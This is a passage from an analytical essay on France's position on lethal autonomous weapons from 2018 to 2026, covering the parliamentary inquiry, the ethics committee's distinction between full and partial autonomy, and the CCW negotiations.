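In November 2018 the French campaigners accused the government of holding a "contradictory position". Tony Fortin of the Observatoire des armements, a French member of the campaign, told Human Rights Watch (2018) that Macron had rejected autonomous weapons while France refused to start negotiations on a ban, and that the ministry was developing weapons over which humans had less and less control. He cited Man-Machine Teaming, the combat aircraft research programme that Parly had announced that March. One of its stated aims was to give the aircraft's systems more autonomy and artificial intelligence.

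The Campagne contre les robots tueurs listed others:

- Neuron, an unmanned aircraft that Dassault leads, has the aim of detecting, locating and recognising targets on the ground autonomously.
- Safran's FURIOUS programme is developing robots to work alongside an infantry section.
- Nexter's Optio, a ground robot with a 20 mm cannon, can lock on to a target by itself, but a human gives the order to fire.

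None of this proves that France was secretly building the weapons it had renounced. Even Macron's stricter test allowed a robot that aims by itself and waits for a human to fire, since he had said the machine could prepare everything. The campaigners mostly described the programmes as steps that made full autonomy more feasible, and suggested that fear of falling behind was a motive. ECFR's *Not smart enough*, written outside the campaign, describes French motives similarly: France treats AI as part of geopolitical competition and has a clear interest in its military uses.

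The accusation is more convincing when it concerns other countries' weapons. Parly repeatedly said in 2018 that France would not let killer robots emerge, and at Saclay she warned that irresponsible states might develop them or non-state groups acquire them. A French promise not to deploy them does not address either danger. The government responded by seeking principles that everyone could accept. In its letter to Parly, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that the Franco-German proposals seemed to reflect "a desire to be seen as doing 'something'". This criticism is too harsh, given how hard it was to get the United States and Russia to agree to anything, but non-binding measures fall short of a promise to prevent the weapons from emerging.

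### The parliamentary inquiry of 2020

The National Assembly's defence committee set up an inquiry into lethal autonomous weapons in November 2019. Over almost seven months, de Ganay and Gouttefarde held about thirty hearings with officials, officers, manufacturers, lawyers and researchers, and met campaigners in Washington. Their July 2020 report largely endorsed the government's policy.

They concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist but might appear in the medium term, and strongly opposed developing them. They also opposed a preemptive ban, which they thought might deprive France of the benefits of AI and autonomy and would be as dangerous as letting states develop LAWS without any control. They wanted the CCW to adopt a solemn political declaration or a resolution at its 2021 review conference, and supported the French idea of an annual expert debate on the state of the technology.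 Their draft resolution for the Assembly also called for a common European position and more money for military AI.

The claim that a ban would damage research is the weak point. The deputies worried that the ban the European Parliament had called for in 2018 could stop funding for programmes that also had other purposes. Yet a draft rule for the European Defence Fund would deny money to lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility of meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage people, and the deputies did not object to it, provided that the fund could still pay for research on autonomy in weapons. So they accepted that a binding limit could be written to leave room for research. A funding rule is much easier to revise than a treaty, but the example suggests that the problem was the scope of a ban rather than the idea of one.

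The inquiry also left open the possibility of a future treaty. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020), Gouttefarde told the committee that he hoped the eleven guiding principles would lead from "soft law" to binding treaty rules. In the same session, he warned against France restricting its own research into robotics and autonomy.

In a note attached to the report, Bastien Lachaud, a member of the inquiry from the left-wing party La France insoumise, saw a contradiction between calling for limits on LAWS and promoting research on military AI, which he blamed on the fear of falling behind. He argued that other countries would take France's efforts to gain an advantage as a sign that the negotiations were a delaying tactic or a formality. He wanted explicit international red lines for particular cases, including harmful uses of weapons that fell outside France's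 narrow definition of LAWS.

Some deputies have since moved towards a treaty. In June 2026 the Assembly's European affairs committee adopted the *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d'un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026), a draft resolution supporting a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

### Between the campaigners and the military powers

De Ganay and Gouttefarde placed France in a middle group, between the states that wanted an immediate ban and those, led by the United States, that resisted any new commitment. This fairly describes what France said. Macron's argument about responsibility was much like the one made by campaigners for a ban, and France was willing to make political commitments on human control when the United States wanted none.

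France sided with the United States and Russia in opposing treaty negotiations, and it used some of the same arguments. The Campagne contre les robots tueurs noted that French statements since 2016 had called a ban premature and suggested that existing law was enough. France's narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons also suited the military powers. Even Jeangène Vilmer, who defends the definition, calls it "a legitimate concern" that France was rejecting something nobody had wanted.

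France's position probably mattered little inside the CCW in the short run, because the United States or Russia could still have blocked a treaty. Campaigners still thought France could help by siding with the majority of states, and a change in its position might have led some other European governments to change theirs.

French opposition mattered more outside the CCW. Bénédicte Jeannerod, the director of Human Rights Watch in France, told the inquiry that the most effective route to a strong treaty would probably mean leaving the convention and its consensus rule, as states had done for mines and cluster munitions. France insisted that the CCW was the only credible forum, where the powers least interested in a treaty could block one. A separate process would still have lacked those powers, but France's participation would have given it a permanent member of the Security Council and major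 arms exporter, and a better chance of attracting other countries with modern armed forces.

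## Full and partial autonomy: what France meant by human control

Parly had promised that France would never deploy a weapon that operated without any human control, but most of the weapons that armies were likely to buy would remain under some human control. On 10 January 2020 she asked her ministry's new Defence Ethics Committee for an opinion on the subject. The committee responded in April 2021 with its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), whose categories French diplomats used from then on.

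### The committee's two categories

The committee was wary of the word "autonomous", pointing out that people write the rules in every such machine's software, including any that let it disregard the others. It therefore sorted weapons by how much their designers allow them to change.

The committee uses "LAWS" to mean a weapon that can change its own rules of operation and so may leave the framework its commanders gave it. It can compute a decision and act on it without a commander having assessed the situation. A partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS, or SALIA in French) stays within its framework. Commanders assess the situation and then assign it tasks such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, within limits of time and space. It also needs safeguards against failure, misuse, and commanders who stop assessing the situation or reporting on it.

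Under these definitions, a partially autonomous weapon may find, identify and attack a target without human approval, but it may not change its own mission.

The committee left out software that only supports decisions, even when it is used in combat. This is a large omission, because a program that recommends targets to an officer can influence an attack as much as the software inside a missile. The committee thought that such programs raised separate ethical questions that other studies could take up.

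The committee gave four reasons for rejecting LAWS. The weapons would break the chain of command and conflict with the French constitutional principle that the authorities must be free to decide how to use the armed forces. There could be no assurance that they would comply with IHL, and they would be contrary to the honour, dignity, restraint and humanity expected of French soldiers. The first two reasons mainly concern an army's control over its own weapons, which helps explain why the committee could be so firm. Jeangène Vilmer, who was a member, writes that a weapon able to set its own rules would be unpredictable and therefore "militarily useless".

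The committee also wanted France to refuse to manufacture or export LAWS. But it recommended continuing research into autonomy, partly so that French forces could neutralise an enemy's autonomous weapons. Research on defeating these weapons may be hard to separate from research on building them. To address this, the committee proposed a strict ethical and legal framework for the research, including legal reviews.

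### The conditions for partial autonomy

The committee saw military advantages in partially autonomous weapons, including speed, precision and the ability to stay in an area for a long time. Jeangène Vilmer gives the example of defence against hypersonic missiles or swarms, which leave people very little time to react. The weapons could also keep soldiers out of danger, although the committee worried that this would tempt commanders to use them too often. Its other concerns included cyberattacks, escalation, unclear responsibility and operators who no longer understand what the weapon is doing.

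It therefore attached 25 guidelines. The most concrete ones limit what the weapon can do during a mission:

- The command sets a framework for every mission, covering the target, the limits in space and time, and the rules of engagement.
- Only the chain of command may change the targets or cancel the mission.
- In an emergency, the chain of command must explicitly validate any new framework.
- One weapon may not give another a mission outside the original framework unless the chain of command has validated it.
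- Mechanisms must keep the weapon under human control, including emergency deactivation "if necessary".

The committee was vaguer about machine learning. It asked the ministry to specify when a weapon may keep learning during a mission, but did not rule this out. In Jeangène Vilmer's stricter summary, humans must be involved before a weapon uses what it has learned to program new tasks. Learning during a mission is one of the harder cases for the French distinction, because a weapon that changes what it classifies as a "military truck" might start attacking different things without changing any of its formal orders.

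The committee held that the difference between full and partial autonomy could not depend only on soldiers using a weapon properly. The design also had to prevent misuse, so a weapon able to rewrite its own mission would not count as partially autonomous just because its crew promised not to let it.

### The two papers of September 2021

On 27 September 2021, France presented these categories to the GGE in two papers. One of them, *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), proposed that states commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these weapons much as Parly had at Saclay, adding that they did not depend on a chain of command and could change their mission without human validation. For partially autonomous weapons, it proposed that states adopt national measures on legal review, testing,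 training, accountability and human control.

France defined partial autonomy more loosely than the committee did. It mentioned only "a specific framework of action", without the committee's limits in time and space, and moved the technical safeguards into the list of national measures.

The joint outline by France and Germany restored the limits in time and space, and added production and deployment to the list of things states would renounce. Neither paper included exports in that commitment, although the committee had wanted France to refuse them. The joint paper also gave the more detailed account of human control:

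- **Development:** states test and certify the weapon to find out how reliable and predictable it is and how it may interact with its surroundings, and review whether it is lawful.
- **Deployment:** commanders define or validate the objective, the types of target and the limits in time and space.
- **Use:** operators can assess whether the weapon is complying with IHL. A human approves any substantial change to the mission, and there are communication links and a way to deactivate the weapon.
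- **After use:** states review what the weapon did, investigate credible allegations of violations, and discipline or prosecute those responsible.

Developers, commanders and operators must always understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. This is probably the most demanding requirement in either paper, particularly for weapons that rely on machine learning.

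Both papers also require humans to make the "critical decisions" on the use of force. Macron insisted on a human "go or no-go decision", but the French paper lets commanders assign engagement itself to the machine. The critical decisions must therefore include some that people make earlier, such as where to send the weapon and what it may attack. In the joint paper, humans exercise judgement "in the framework and context of an attack", which could mean approving each strike or approving a mission that leads to several.

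The duty to keep a way of deactivating the weapon applies "unless technically not feasible". This exception has plausible reasons, since an enemy may jam the radio link or a missile may be seconds from impact. But feasibility depends partly on design, and a manufacturer that leaves out a radio link has made remote deactivation infeasible. France and Germany applied the same exception to mechanisms for stopping a weapon that had overridden its mission framework, the situation in which people would most need them. They did not propose anyone to judge whether a state was using the exception honestly.

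Neither paper specified the framework's legal form. The framework had a "preambular" and an "operative" part, like a treaty, and states would "commit" to its provisions, but states can also make commitments in a political declaration. Leaving the form open allowed discussion of the content with states that did not want a treaty, but it also made it unclear how strong a commitment France was asking for.

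### One weapon under two definitions

Jeangène Vilmer lists the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, among existing weapons that could count as partially autonomous. A commander might send one to circle over a defined area for two hours and attack any enemy air-defence radar it detects, without anyone approving the strike.

France classifies a weapon by who set its mission and whether the weapon can change it. In this case the commander has assessed the situation, chosen the type of target, and set limits in time and space. The Harop will search and attack, but it cannot decide to hunt trucks instead or move to another area. It is therefore partially autonomous, and France would allow an army to use it, subject to legal review, training and the other safeguards.

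The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC look instead at whether a human intervenes in the strike itself, a test the ICRC used again in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). By that test the Harop is an autonomous weapon, however precise its orders were, because the commander knows what kind of target it will attack but not which radar it will hit, when, or who will be nearby. If an operator had watched a video feed and picked the radar, the Harop would not have counted as autonomous.

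The Harop could still be legal under the broader definition. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the rest, so a munition that reliably attacks only radars would probably be allowed under strict limits. France and the ICRC disagree much more about a similar munition sent to attack soldiers. The ICRC would ban it, while under the French papers it could still count as partially autonomous as long as it kept to its orders.

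The narrow usage of "autonomy" has lasted in France, even among people who want a treaty. *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), on the government information site Vie publique, quotes the National Assembly report on that year's draft resolution for a binding treaty. The report defines autonomy as a system's ability to determine how it acts, or even to assign itself a mission or depart from the original intention.

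### What France had given up

It is hard to name a weapon that would fail the French test if the Harop passes it. Jeangène Vilmer accepts that this is a fair concern and adds that rejecting the extreme case of full autonomy may have made the more realistic weapons look legitimate.

He replies that the committee wanted to make the debate more rigorous. People tend to assume that a weapon is either autonomous or not, whereas armies will add autonomy gradually. Setting aside the extreme case focuses attention on the weapons that matter, and whether those are acceptable depends on the conditions. He adds that little in the opinion was radically new to people who had followed the debate.

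This is a reasonable defence of the committee, which attached fairly detailed conditions to partial autonomy, but a less convincing one of France's diplomacy. France wanted an international renunciation of weapons that no state wanted, while leaving states to write their own rules for almost all the weapons they were likely to use. It also told the GGE that partially autonomous weapons "could bring important operational benefits", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that France was not legitimising them. The renunciation could still have some value if technology made fully autonomous weapons more attractive than they looked in 2021.

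### The review conference of December 2021

Yann Hwang, France's ambassador, presided over the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which opened on 13 December that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*.

The parties missed the deadline they had set in 2019 for a normative and operational framework. The conference adopted a final declaration acknowledging that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that states should not develop or use any that cannot comply with it. This was compatible with the French position, but also with the positions of states that saw no need for new rules. The conference did not open negotiations on a treaty. The GGE met for ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus, taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols. That wording allowed for a new protocol but did not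 commit the parties to one.

### From two tiers to a protocol

Parly left office in May 2022, but her successors kept the distinction. That August, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) proposed what they called a two-tier approach. States would outlaw fully autonomous weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. They took much of the detail from the Franco-German outline, including the duty to be able to deactivate a weapon and an exception to that duty. They left out the expert committee that France and Germany had wanted since 2017.

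The seven states also argued that weapons which cannot comply with IHL are already "de facto prohibited", and that fully autonomous ones are therefore unlawful. This argument has the advantage of relying on existing law, which binds even states that would never sign a new treaty, but it also helps those who say a new treaty is unnecessary. The word "completely" also makes the category very narrow, since a government can nearly always point to an officer who ordered the weapon's launch.

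The biggest change came in 2024, when France told the UN secretary-general in a submission that it supported "the negotiation and adoption of an Additional Protocol to the CCW". In 2018 it had called a legally binding instrument neither realistic nor desirable. It still insisted on the CCW and its consensus rule, but it no longer objected to a treaty in principle.

France attached draft elements worked out with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. They apply to weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets "without further human intervention". This definition is close to the ICRC's and would make the Harop in the example a lethal autonomous weapon. The French distinction then determines whether states must prohibit the weapon or regulate it. The list of prohibitions is also longer. Besides weapons outside human control, it covers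 weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and those whose effects users cannot limit, anticipate and control as the law requires.

The human control standard changed less, and in one respect it became weaker. France wrote that humans must make informed decisions about deployment and use, and have enough information about the potential target, the weapon and the context to ensure that force is lawful. States would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. But the draft elements no longer explicitly require the ability to deactivate the weapon. In its submission, France also required human understanding, monitoring and judgement only "to the extent required by international humanitarian law", and states disagree about how much that law requires.

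France also did not want to ban many more weapons than before. In November, France (2024) told the CCW parties that it wanted to prohibit systems acting "without any form of human subordination". It thought other autonomous weapons required national measures to ensure respect for IHL, rather than a ban.

The two-tier idea spread well beyond the states that first proposed it. In September 2025, 42 states declared the GGE's draft rules ready for negotiation and described the two-tier approach as "widely supported" (*Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). Brazil, which had wanted a negotiating mandate in 2018, led the group, and Moyes counts 14 NATO members in it, including France and Germany.

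### The agreement of November 2026

The GGE finished its work in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a future instrument, "without prejudging its nature". The elements include a characterisation of LAWS and a requirement for control and human judgement.

France was pleased with the result. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report confirmed the combination of prohibitions and regulations. It also said the report lacked legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission, technical standards for testing, and practical arrangements for accountability. The lack of limits on changing mission parameters is the most awkward omission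 for France, because its distinction between full and partial autonomy depends on whether a weapon can change its mission.

Other delegations were less satisfied. Austria complained that a few states had introduced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, and argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States wanted more time for expert work on how existing law applies.

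France took a position between these. In its opening statement, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), it hoped for a new mandate "to discuss a future instrument". The next day it said the mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. This was consistent with its long-standing preference for keeping the military powers in the talks. France had also signalled before the conference that it would settle for less than a negotiating mandate.

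On 10 November, France's national human rights institution, the Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH, 2026), supported a legally binding instrument and called on France to push the CCW parties to negotiate an additional protocol. France had supported such a protocol since 2024, so the two disagreed mostly about how much effort France should put into getting one.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union, and the states had to talk informally. Early on 21 November they agreed to start elaborating an international instrument on LAWS over the next two years, according to *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026), an AFP report in Le Quotidien. A majority favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia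 opposed one. Some countries had refused the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead, so the states will draft rules without having decided whether the rules will be binding.

The campaigners' coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, called the mandate watered down and said it did not really open the way to a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch was also disappointed. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the coming talks would have to specify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can regulate instead. France has argued for this division since 2021, but states have yet to agree which weapons belong in each category.
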